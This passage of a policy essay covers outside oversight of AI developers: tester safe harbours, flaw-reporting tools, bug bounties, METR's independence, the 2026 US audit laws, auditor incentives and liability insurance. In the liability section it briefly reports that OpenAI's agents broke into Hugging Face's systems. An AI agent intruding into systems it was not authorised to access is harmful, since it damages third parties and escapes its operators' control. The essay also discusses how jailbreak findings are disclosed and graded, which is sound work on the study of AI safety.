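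How well a safe harbour protects testers depends largely on who decides what counts as good faith. In 2024 Anthropic and Meta had safe harbours for conventional security research, but both reserved "final and sole discretion" over that decision. Such a promise gives testers little assurance, because the company can withdraw it when a finding is embarrassing. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues wanted the protection to depend on the tester's conduct, which the tester could defend in court if necessary.

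Even a well-written safe harbour protects testers only from lawsuits by the developer, not from criminal charges. In some places, getting a model to produce some kinds of content is a crime, whatever the tester's purpose. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but many safety tests, such as checking whether a model gives dangerous medical advice, are not security research in the usual sense.

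No one knows how many people a safe harbour would bring in. The group's evidence comes from informal conversations with colleagues who already test AI, so it leaves out people the rules had scared off. These colleagues described waiting to see what happened to others before starting their own work, and choosing less provocative topics. A safe harbour might therefore bring in more testers and also lead existing ones to take on more provocative topics.

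Developers have adopted only some of this. In July 2023 leading AI companies pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later, the Federation of American Scientists judged that few had kept the pledge. Over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for a safe harbour. After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI had already widened its own safe harbour to include academic research on model safety, though the wording left some doubt about what it covered.

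In 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs flaw-finding programmes for other firms, drew up a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor for developers to use. Its chief legal officer told CyberScoop that the safe harbor builds on the Justice Department's policy. HackerOne saw a need for a common framework, which suggests that protection was still patchy two years after the open letter.

### Telling the right people

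A flaw in one company's model often affects other companies' models too. A company that learns of a flaw has little reason to warn its competitors, so the warning is a public good that the tester has to provide herself by submitting a separate form to each company.

Longpre was also the lead author of *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 proposal on this problem. It called for a standard flaw report with good-faith rules, for developers to build reporting systems and protect the people who use them, and for shared infrastructure to coordinate the response. The Knight Institute, which campaigns for legal protection for researchers and journalists, counted 34 authors from fields including law, security and social science. Longpre called the existing situation "a little bit of the Wild West", according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*.

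*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how a coordination centre could work. Each report would carry tags, and organisations would subscribe to the tags relevant to them. For example, Meta might receive every report tagged with one of its Llama models, while a government agency might receive everything about cybersecurity.

A working version followed a year later in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which first compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws. One of OpenAI's forms had 7 fields, while a form from the research organisation MITRE had 53. Only 3 of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted reports, or which flaws the companies wanted reported.

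The group built FLARE-AI, a tool that replaces these forms with one. A tester says whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and then sees only the questions that apply. The form requires six answers. The tester can then download the report or send it to any of several dozen developers, government agencies and public databases.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to develop FLARE-AI, a tool for reporting AI flaws, and several of the organisations involved have committed to receiving its reports. This is a change since 2024, but committing to receive reports does not commit them to fixing the flaws. The researchers watched testers use prototypes to report real flaws, and corrected questions that were confusing. They leave it to later work to test whether the tool increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs. They also judge that AI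 flaw reporting is decades behind flaw reporting for ordinary software.

A common form doesn't remove every obstacle. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, most channels for reporting ways around a model's safeguards require overly broad secrecy agreements, and developers grade the reports themselves by criteria that testers can't see. The article proposes that an independent clearing house grade them instead.

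### Paid flaw-finding

Companies have long run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws in their software. By 2024 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all ran them, and in August of that year Anthropic announced that it was expanding its model safety bounty. Mozilla's 0DIN programme accepts reports about any company's AI.

For most outsiders, the rules on which findings qualify matter more than the rules on who may take part. Among the forms that Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared, Google's, Anthropic's and one of OpenAI's accept only vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. OpenAI takes reports of harmful content on a separate form. Google sorts attacks on its models' instructions into four categories, accepts three of them in its reward programme, and sends complaints about content elsewhere. A psychologist who found that people believe a chatbot's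 wrong answers when it sounds confident would have discovered a serious problem, but these programmes would probably pay her nothing because the problem doesn't need an attacker to exploit it. The Federation of American Scientists noticed the same bias in 2024, when some companies rewarded people for finding security flaws but few strongly encouraged safety research.

Unclear grading also lowers a tester's expected pay. Suppose a programme offers £10,000, and a tester thinks that 20 hours of work gives her a 10% chance of finding a flaw. If she is certain that the developer would accept it, her expected pay is £1,000, or £50 an hour. If she thinks the chance of acceptance is only 40%, because someone else might report the flaw first or the developer might call it minor, her expected pay falls to £20 an hour. Publishing the grading criteria could help her as much as a larger reward, and would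 cost the developer almost nothing.

These programmes let strangers send in reports without waiting for the developer to choose them, which is a big advantage over the arrangements inside Anthropic and OpenAI. It is hard to tell from the research on reporting whether many strangers do, because Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared forms and procedures but not payments, the number of entrants or the number of flaws that companies fixed.

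### Leaks and redactions

Developers worry that outsiders will leak trade secrets or dangerous knowledge, and the worry has some basis. In an August security update, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier that year. In March attackers stole a digital key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

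METR also limits how many of its own staff know a secret. Its confidentiality rules set six levels of sensitivity (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Working on the developer's equipment, as METR does at Anthropic, should further reduce the risk of leaks because less material leaves the developer's premises. Developers can also set security conditions. Anthropic did so when it resumed outside cybersecurity testing after incidents involving its Claude models, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*.

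The argument about dangerous knowledge is weaker for released models. People who want to misuse a model can already look for ways to do it, and they don't care about the terms of service, so banning tests mainly stops people who would have reported what they found. Publishing a flaw before anyone can fix it would still be dangerous, which is the reason for the 90-day delay. A central store of unfixed flaws would also attract attackers, so FLARE-AI doesn't keep copies of the reports it sends.

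Redaction protects secrets more reliably than trust does, but it can remove much of what makes a report convincing. In March 2026 METR checked five redactions in its review of an Anthropic risk report and found that publishing the missing passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. In November METR had a harder case with its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, it said, the material could speed up other developers.

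METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. This was much better than publishing nothing, but readers largely had to trust that the evidence supported the conclusions, so the report's value depended on METR's independence.

### Do testers go easy on developers?

A tester who wants a company to invite them back has a reason to go easy on it. Gyges (2026), *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and keeps its access only as long as Anthropic likes. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR as a whole would probably have to step aside if its staff who deal with Anthropic had to be as independent as the law requires financial auditors to be.

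Friendly ties with developers are a bigger problem for METR than money. It runs on donations, although developers have given it free use of their models. Goodfire's position is more awkward, since OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in its favour, but other small companies might find it hard to criticise a possible buyer.

METR appears willing to criticize AI companies in its published work. In a review released in May (METR, 2026), it concluded that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the staff survey behind this argument too small and poorly framed, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very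 low, but based on other evidence, and it expected Anthropic to revise the report. METR's November assessment was less favorable to Anthropic. NPR reported that the assessment had raised concern about how close developers are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself, and that some people in the field were calling for new regulation.

These reports show that METR will criticise a developer that gives it access, but they can't show whether METR left out something worse or whether an organisation in a less secure position would have done the same. A tester that works with several developers has less to fear from any one of them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. If one of them had refused to take part again after a bad review, METR would still have had the other three,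 and people would have noticed the absence.

Publishing the terms also helps. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI granted or declined and how that affected its conclusions. It will also give its full, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work as essential. OpenAI can ask Apollo for redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

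None of this gives testers a right to continued access. Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Public money would make testers less dependent on donors, but only a binding contract or a law, like those that require companies to hire auditors, would stop a developer from ending testers' access after a report it disliked.

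## Paid auditors and licensed verification bodies

A law that makes developers hire auditors gives outsiders a steady supply of paying customers, which grants and access agreements don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accounting firm would have to spend £2.4 million a year on a team of AI specialists and could charge £600,000 per audit. If audits are voluntary and only two developers want one each year, the firm would lose £1.2 million a year from doing both and will probably stay out. If the law requires eight developers to have an audit every year and the firm wins five of them, it makes a profit of £600,000 a year, which gives its partners a reason to do the work even if they don't care about AI safety.

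How much safety the public gets from paid audits depends on what the auditor has to check, who picks the auditor, and what happens if the auditor misses something. American lawmakers tried several approaches to these issues in 2026.

### Regulatory markets

Many of the 2026 proposals derive from regulatory markets, an idea Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield published in 2019. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, and Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist. In their scheme, a government chooses the outcome it wants, such as a limit on how often a model gives useful help with making a biological weapon. It then licenses private regulators, which compete to find good ways of checking for that outcome. Every developer has to buy oversight from one of them. The government doesn't test models itself, but it monitors the private regulators and can revoke their licences.

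The attraction of private regulators is that lawmakers still decide how much risk to accept, while specialists make the technical decisions. One regulator might employ biologists to question a model by hand, while another builds automated tests. Either can change its methods in weeks, whereas amending a law can take years. American bills usually call these private regulators independent verification organizations, or IVOs.

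Dean Ball, who helped write the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan, proposed a voluntary version that he calls private governance. Developers that opted into certification would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Gabriel Weil, a law professor in Houston and the most detailed critic of these schemes, notes in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that Ball likens the arrangement to bank supervision.

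Fathom, a non-profit funded by philanthropists, turned the idea into model legislation. Its *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* argues that direct regulation can't keep pace with AI, and that state-by-state regulation would produce conflicting rules that small developers lack the lawyers to follow. IVOs staffed by experts from outside both industry and government would keep their tests up to date. A certificate would be a "gold standard" seal that wins customers, and states could recognise one another's certificates much as they do driving licences. If winning customers weren't enough of an incentive, a state could add protection from lawsuits.

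The argument about speed is the best of these, because developers release new models every few months and a test written into law in 2024 would be of little use now. I put less weight on the seal because, as Weil points out, the customer who buys a certified model is often not the person it would harm. That objection applies to more than Fathom's plan.

Compulsory and voluntary audits affect competition differently, although both are described in the same terms. A required audit costs every covered developer about the same, so none falls behind its rivals by paying for it. When audits are voluntary, only the developers that volunteer bear the cost, and the most careless developer can opt out. Hadfield has praised Connecticut's voluntary pilot as a working version of independent verification, but her original scheme with Clark required developers to buy it, and the pilot does not.

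### What the 2026 measures require

| Measure | Who needs an audit | Who picks and pays the auditor | What a pass earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act, signed 6 July | Developers of the largest models with yearly revenue above $500 million, every year from 2028 | The developer | No special reward; skipping the audit risks a fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California's SB 813, signed 9 September | Nobody | A developer that wants an assessment | Evidence that a court may consider |
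| California's AB 1405, signed 9 September | Nobody; it sets rules for auditors | The audited company may pay | Nothing by itself |
| Connecticut's pilot, passed in spring 2026 | Nobody | A company that wants a certificate | A seal, and support as evidence in lawsuits |
| Virginia's SB 384 | Nobody; it orders a study | Not decided | Not decided |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, proposed in July | Large developers every year; very large ones at least every six months | The developer | No special reward; violations risk fines of up to $1 million a day |

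Illinois was the first state to require audits of leading developers. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Each large developer must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. An outside auditor then checks whether the developer has followed the law's requirements on frameworks.

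The developer writes that framework itself, so an audit like this mainly shows whether the company did what it promised. A company that promises to test each new model for 200 hours and tests for 150 could get a worse report than one that promises 50 and does 50. The law does require the framework to cover certain topics, such as how the developer secures unreleased models.

The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted documents, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The public gets a summary and a copy of the report, from which the developer can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the law gives state officials no explicit right to see the full report either. Illinois would therefore depend heavily on the auditor, because officials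 could not easily check whether a reassuring summary matched the findings.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further. It has two tiers, and the lower one resembles Illinois's law. A large developer, with at least $1 billion in AI development spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years, would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its framework. A very large developer, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, would also have to retain a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework is good enough. Under the bill, a framework is good enough if it reduces risk to the point where a model's expected benefits are greater than its catastrophic risk.

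That is much harder to judge than whether a company kept its promises, and judging it would involve a wider range of outsiders. It requires estimating the chance that a model helps a terrorist and putting a value on the model's benefits. An IVO could subcontract parts of the work to specialists while remaining responsible for all of it, so a biosecurity group or a university economics department could contribute without getting a licence.

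The IVO would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, which would stop a developer from negotiating over a draft that officials never see. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. Officials could also overrule redactions that hide too much. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing the risks of the most advanced AI. King likes that the bill licenses verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law.

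The bill is still pending in a House committee, with sponsors from both parties, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. If it doesn't pass before a new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The bill would also block states from imposing their own audit duties on developers for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists Illinois's law among those the bill targets, so a stronger federal audit could replace Illinois's weaker one before the state's first audits begin.

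Virginia has gone the least far. The General Assembly's *Chapter 426* requires a state commission to report by 1 November 2026 on whether IVOs would be feasible, what they would cost and whether anyone can measure the risks they would certify. Connecticut's pilot lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs, and a policy institute at the University of Connecticut will evaluate the results. Fathom, which campaigned for the pilot, calls it a proof of concept. But because participation is voluntary and careful companies are more likely to sign up, the institute will struggle to isolate the effect of verification.

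On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered several federal departments and agencies to take a more active role in dealing with AI risks. WSGR Data Advisor describes the executive order as consistent with the administration's preference for voluntary cooperation with companies and for avoiding "overly burdensome regulation". Illinois's law may be more vulnerable to a federal challenge than other states' AI safety laws because it requires audits, though it is far from clear that a challenge will come.

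### What happened to California's liability shield

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September, together with AB 1405 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). Weil was wrong to write in July that SB 813 had failed, but the signed law is very different from the version he criticised because it contains no liability shield.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the signed text and summaries of the earlier drafts. The first version to address AI made certification an affirmative defence, so a developer sued over harm from a certified model could defeat the claim by pointing to the certificate. A later version created a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the signed law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive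 of" a lawsuit. A good audit may help the developer, though a bad one could presumably help the person suing.

The signed law also states that nobody has to hire an IVO. This leaves the incentive rather weak. Suppose a developer expects to pay £10 million a year in damages, and certification costs £2 million. A shield that defeated 80% of claims would save it £8 million, so it would seek certification. If the certificate is only useful as evidence and cuts damages by 10%, it saves £1 million, which is less than it costs. The developer might still want the certificate to impress customers, or because it expects audits to become compulsory.

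Restoring the shield would bring in more developers at the expense of the people they harm, who would lose the £8 million. It could also make developers less careful. Suppose a monitoring system costs £1 million, would prevent £3 million of claims, and isn't on the IVO's list of requirements. A developer with no shield would buy it, but one whose shield defeats 80% of claims would save only £600,000 in claims, so it wouldn't. Weil makes the same objection in general terms, arguing that a shield rewards developers for doing what earns the shield rather than for reducing risk by whatever means works best.

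Connecticut's version gives verified companies "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits, which Weil describes as helping them in court without shielding them entirely. That seems a reasonable compromise only if the certificate is hard to get, because even a small legal benefit is too much for an easy one.

### Who could do the audits

Business groups have argued that California was trying to regulate a profession that barely exists. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators, quotes a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and enough resources for complex audits. By July 2026 California had not enacted any requirement for independent AI audits,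 although earlier drafts of at least three bills had included one.

The objection is partly circular, because few people will train as AI auditors until somebody has to hire them. California chose to organise the supply of auditors first. Under SB 813, a state agency has until the start of 2028 to decide what qualifies an auditor as an IVO, and it must set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The companion law creates a public register of auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 2029, only auditors on the register may sell audits of the controls a company needs to comply with California's AI laws.

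AB 1405 gives licensed accountants an easier route by treating those who follow their profession's own rules as meeting its independence standards and report requirements. This fits Olson's expectation that well-organised professions with their own credentials would be among the first to act. Accountants are used to checking whether a company's records match what it did, which is most of what a compliance audit involves, but they have no particular advantage in judging whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent.

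The day after signing those two laws, Newsom signed SB 1119, which creates some demand for audits. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes it as the only US law that requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. It doesn't address the catastrophes covered by the Illinois law, but it may do more to draw in new professions. An auditor needs someone who understands children to help judge whether a chatbot is safe for a lonely 13-year-old. The psychologist who studies people's trust in faulty AI systems could do this work for a fee, without a grant or a developer's permission.

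Developers have been more supportive of auditing laws than the associations that represent much of their industry. OpenAI supported SB 813 and AB 1405, while the Business Software Alliance opposed them for adding rules on top of unfinished national and international standards, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also backed Illinois's mandatory audits. They may believe in audits, and they can also afford them more easily than smaller rivals can. Either way, their support makes it harder to argue that audits would cripple the industry.

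### When the client picks the auditor

In nearly all these schemes, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Weil argues that this will make auditors lenient. An auditor wants repeat business, and a developer that can choose among several auditors will pick the one most likely to give it a clean report. Competition among auditors, which is meant to improve the tests, may instead make them easier to pass.

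He draws a comparison with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that wanted to sell a bundle of mortgages needed an agency to rate how safe the bundle was. The bank paid for the rating and could choose whichever agency offered the highest one. Agencies gave their top grade to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. They had reputations to protect, but the banks paid their fees and investors bore most of the losses.

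Defenders of IVOs reply that the government can revoke a licence. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for letting officials do this to any verifier whose work fails in practice. Under the bill, an IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it could show that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

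Whether that threat would work depends on how likely the IVO is to get caught. Suppose an IVO makes £500,000 a year from each of six developers and expects to keep each for ten years, so each client is worth £5 million and the whole business £30 million. It then finds a serious flaw at one of them. If reporting the flaw carries a 30% chance of losing that client, the expected loss is £1.5 million. Staying quiet puts the whole £30 million at risk, so it is more profitable than reporting only if the chance of getting caught and losing the licence is below 5%.

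Revocation should keep an auditor honest about a flaw that causes frequent small accidents, because the chance of getting caught is probably well above 5%. But if a flaw has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster, waiting for the disaster won't catch an auditor who left it out. Someone has to find the omission first by checking the auditor's work. Weil replies to the defenders that a government needs technical expertise and enough independence to resist powerful companies before it can second-guess verifiers, and that a government with both would have less need for verifiers.

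He overstates this a little, because checking a sample of someone's work takes fewer experts than doing all of it. But the government still needs some people who can tell a good audit from a bad one, and developers can pay those people far more than a ministry can.

A shortage of auditors would also weaken the threat of revoking a licence. If a state has approved only five IVOs and revokes the licence of one, the other four have to take on its clients at short notice, so officials may hesitate to do it. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, gave up its right to audit public companies in 2002 after its client Enron collapsed. This was a severe punishment, but it came after investors had lost their money.

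Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have little to lose except its licence. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, a small non-profit might refuse to assess a dangerous model, since a single lawsuit could bankrupt it. But the bill would also protect IVOs that were careless. Weil would prefer to make developers carry liability insurance, so that the insurer judging the risk also pays if its judgement is wrong.

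Defenders of IVOs also point to Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of electrical products. Manufacturers pay for its tests, yet the tests are good. Weil thinks this works because a faulty toaster would usually hurt the person who bought it, so manufacturers lose sales if the mark becomes unreliable. An AI model that attacks a hospital's computers, by contrast, may not harm the company that bought it. He adds that the laboratory earned its reputation in its early decades, when it answered to fire insurers, who lost money if a building burned down.

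### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on whether these conflicts of interest matter and can be fixed comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits since the 1990s. Each plant chose and paid a state-approved auditor, which is close to what the FRONTIER Act proposes for very large developers.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator over two years. They took 473 plants and left 240 of them under the old rules. For the other 233, they made several changes:

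- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could no longer choose.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff visited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot from chimneys, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, which is hard to explain unless the auditors made them up.

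Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The drop in emissions is the more important result for AI, because an honest report is only useful if somebody acts on it. Plants had reason to act because the regulator could impose heavy penalties, including closure, on the worst offenders.

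The experiment made all its changes at once, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. If random assignment produced most of the effect, then a law that lets developers choose their auditors has a serious flaw. If the repeat measurements did, a government could leave that choice to developers and spend its money on checking the auditors' work. I suspect the two depend on each other, because an auditor who doesn't rely on the plant for business still has little reason to climb a chimney and take a reading if nobody will check it.

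Audits of AI are harder to check than audits of chimney emissions, where the law sets a numerical limit and two engineers with the same probe should get nearly the same reading. Competent, honest evaluators could examine the same AI model and disagree about whether its benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor's deliberate leniency would therefore be hard to distinguish from an honest difference of opinion. Repeat checks would work better on the factual parts of an AI audit, such as whether the developer ran the tests it promised and monitored every copy of a model.

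There are also far fewer leading AI developers than factories. A regulator could still assign qualified auditors to eight developers at random, but it would learn much less from comparing the results than Duflo and colleagues did from 473 plants.

### Rewarding auditors for vigilance

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) argue in *Both Eyes Open* that paying auditors for each problem they find, to counter the temptation to overlook problems, would backfire. They model Clark and Hadfield's regulatory market with evolutionary game theory, in which companies and private regulators gradually copy whichever strategies have had the highest payoffs.

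Bova and colleagues call payments for catching unsafe conduct "bounty incentives". Under these, a thorough auditor can end up earning nothing, because the developer learns to act safely and leaves the auditor nothing to find. Developers with lax auditors act unsafely, and their auditors don't notice. Bova and colleagues instead recommend "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays the auditor unless it finds that the auditor missed unsafe conduct it should have caught.

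Suppose, for example, that a thorough audit costs £200,000 more than a lax one, a lax audit catches nothing, and the government later discovers 60% of the unsafe conduct that auditors miss.

| | Thorough auditor | Lax auditor |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer does | Behaves safely | Cuts corners |
| Auditor's gain from a £500,000 bounty per catch | −£200,000 | £0 |
| Auditor's gain from a £500,000 payment, lost if the government finds a miss | £300,000 | £200,000 |

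With the bounty, the thorough auditor loses money because it has deterred its client from misbehaving, but with the vigilant payment it earns more than the lax one. The second result depends on how many missed problems the government discovers. If it discovered only 30% of them, the lax auditor would expect to earn £350,000, more than the thorough one. In this example the government has to find at least 40%, which is the extra cost of a thorough audit divided by the payment. A larger payment would lower that figure, so a government with few experts of its own could partly compensate by paying auditors more.

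Bounties can still suit independent testers who look for flaws in released models. Software always seems to have more flaws to find, and a tester who finds nothing can move on to another company, unlike an auditor who has to return to the same developer every year.

The model is simple, and nobody has tested it on real AI auditors. But its main conclusion, that auditors should lose something when a second check shows they were wrong, matches that of the Gujarat experiment. The revocation rule in the FRONTIER Act follows similar logic, because an IVO keeps its licence and its income unless it missed a problem. An IVO could therefore protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness along with a recommended remedy. The government would then receive long reports in which serious flaws are hard to find.

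SB 813 and the lower tier of the FRONTIER Act forbid fees that depend on an audit's result, so an auditor can't earn a bonus for passing a client or a bounty for failing one. The FRONTIER Act would also let officials order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. This is the closest American equivalent to sending a second engineer to repeat a chimney test. The bill doesn't say how often officials should order these assessments. If they did so only after an accident, the power would have little effect on an auditor's decisions beforehand.

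None of the measures in the table has adopted the other half of the Gujarat reform, so developers would still choose their auditors, and no central pool would pay those auditors. According to the California committee's analysis, Anthropic has suggested that governments fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding, so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer for money. Pooling needn't cost more. Eight developers that would each have paid an auditor £600,000 could each pay that amount into a pool instead, and a regulator could assign the auditors by lot. Developers would probably object to opening their most secret systems to a firm they hadn't chosen, but the regulator could let them reject an auditor with a genuine conflict of interest, such as one that also works for a rival on product development.

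Even then, individual auditors might hope to work for the developer one day, and developers pay very well. Earlier drafts of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The signed law bars them only from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

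## Liability and insurance

If courts can make a developer pay for the harm its AI causes, the developer may buy liability insurance, which covers those damages in return for a yearly premium. The insurer then has a stronger reason than a paid auditor to assess accurately how dangerous the developer's systems are, because it loses money when it is wrong. It also gains from getting the developer to make those systems safer. It could hire testers and researchers for both jobs.

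Liability may fail to draw insurers into AI safety work if victims can't win in court, developers don't buy cover, or insurers find it easier to raise premiums than to investigate.

### How an insurer can influence a developer

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 billion in harm and would have to pay for all of it. Its expected damages are $20 million a year. A monitoring system that costs $6 million a year would halve the risk and cut expected damages by $10 million a year, so a developer without insurance would buy it. A developer that pays a fixed premium of $25 million would not buy it, because the savings would go to the insurer. Economists use the term moral hazard for this tendency to take less care when someone else pays for the damage. The insurer can fix it by taking $10 million off the premium of any developer that installs the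 system.

An insurer can offer a discount for precautions only if it knows which ones work. Weil, who prefers insurers to independent verification organizations, expects insurers to base premiums on how much computing power a developer uses for training, how its models perform in safety tests and how widely it releases them. Insurers would charge extra for anything they couldn't judge, so a developer could save money by disclosing more.

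Insurers can also attach conditions to coverage. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, insures AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Its customers must meet a safety standard called AIUC-1, and outside evaluators check them every quarter, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Insurers can refuse to pay customers who break the terms of their policies. They can also make customers pay the first part of any loss, so that customers still have a reason to be careful.

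Inspections can continue for as long as the policy runs, because the insurer's money stays at risk. Weil proposes that each policy cover all of a developer's work for a year. A large new training run, or a decision to let anyone download a model, would trigger a new assessment. Insurers of American nuclear plants already inspect them and rate their safety, as Trout notes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026).

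An insurer's last resort is to refuse cover. CSIS gives an example from 2012, when the United States and its allies cut off the liability insurance of tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so the tankers could not unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply. But AI developers can train and sell a model without insurance. A refusal matters more to a small company that sells AI tools to large businesses, since its customers may ask for proof of cover before signing a contract.

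### Who has to pay for the harm

An insurer covers what its customer legally owes, which may be much less than the harm. In the example, suppose victims win only half their cases. The monitoring system would then save $5 million a year in damages, which is less than it costs. A $1 million legal team that reduced the victims' chance of winning from 50% to 25% would also save $5 million, so the developer and its insurer would both do better to hire the legal team.

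The US administration is relying on this uncertain area of law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, President Trump's AI task force warned developers to report incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but did not specify what would happen to those that didn't. Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak for this purpose. Few precedents address how careful a developer has to be, or how to divide the blame between the company that built a model and the customer who told it what to do.

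Contracts shift much of the risk to customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months, except in copyright and similar claims. Someone who isn't a customer has no contract to rely on. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of what the agents had done and $100 million of computing power for public defences. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its report.

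Europe doesn't offer a clear alternative. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. A revised law on defective products now covers software, but CSIS doubts that it will lead to many successful claims.

Trout wants developers to be liable for certain catastrophes even when nobody can prove they were careless. Insurers would then have less reason to spend money arguing about blame. He points to American laws of the 1910s that made employers responsible for injuries at work. Insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machines and working practices also improved over those years, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall insurance caused. Clear liability at least gave insurers a reason to pay for engineers.

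### A loss bigger than the company

No court can collect more from a developer than the developer has. A company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause is called judgment-proof, and the damages it could never pay don't deter it.

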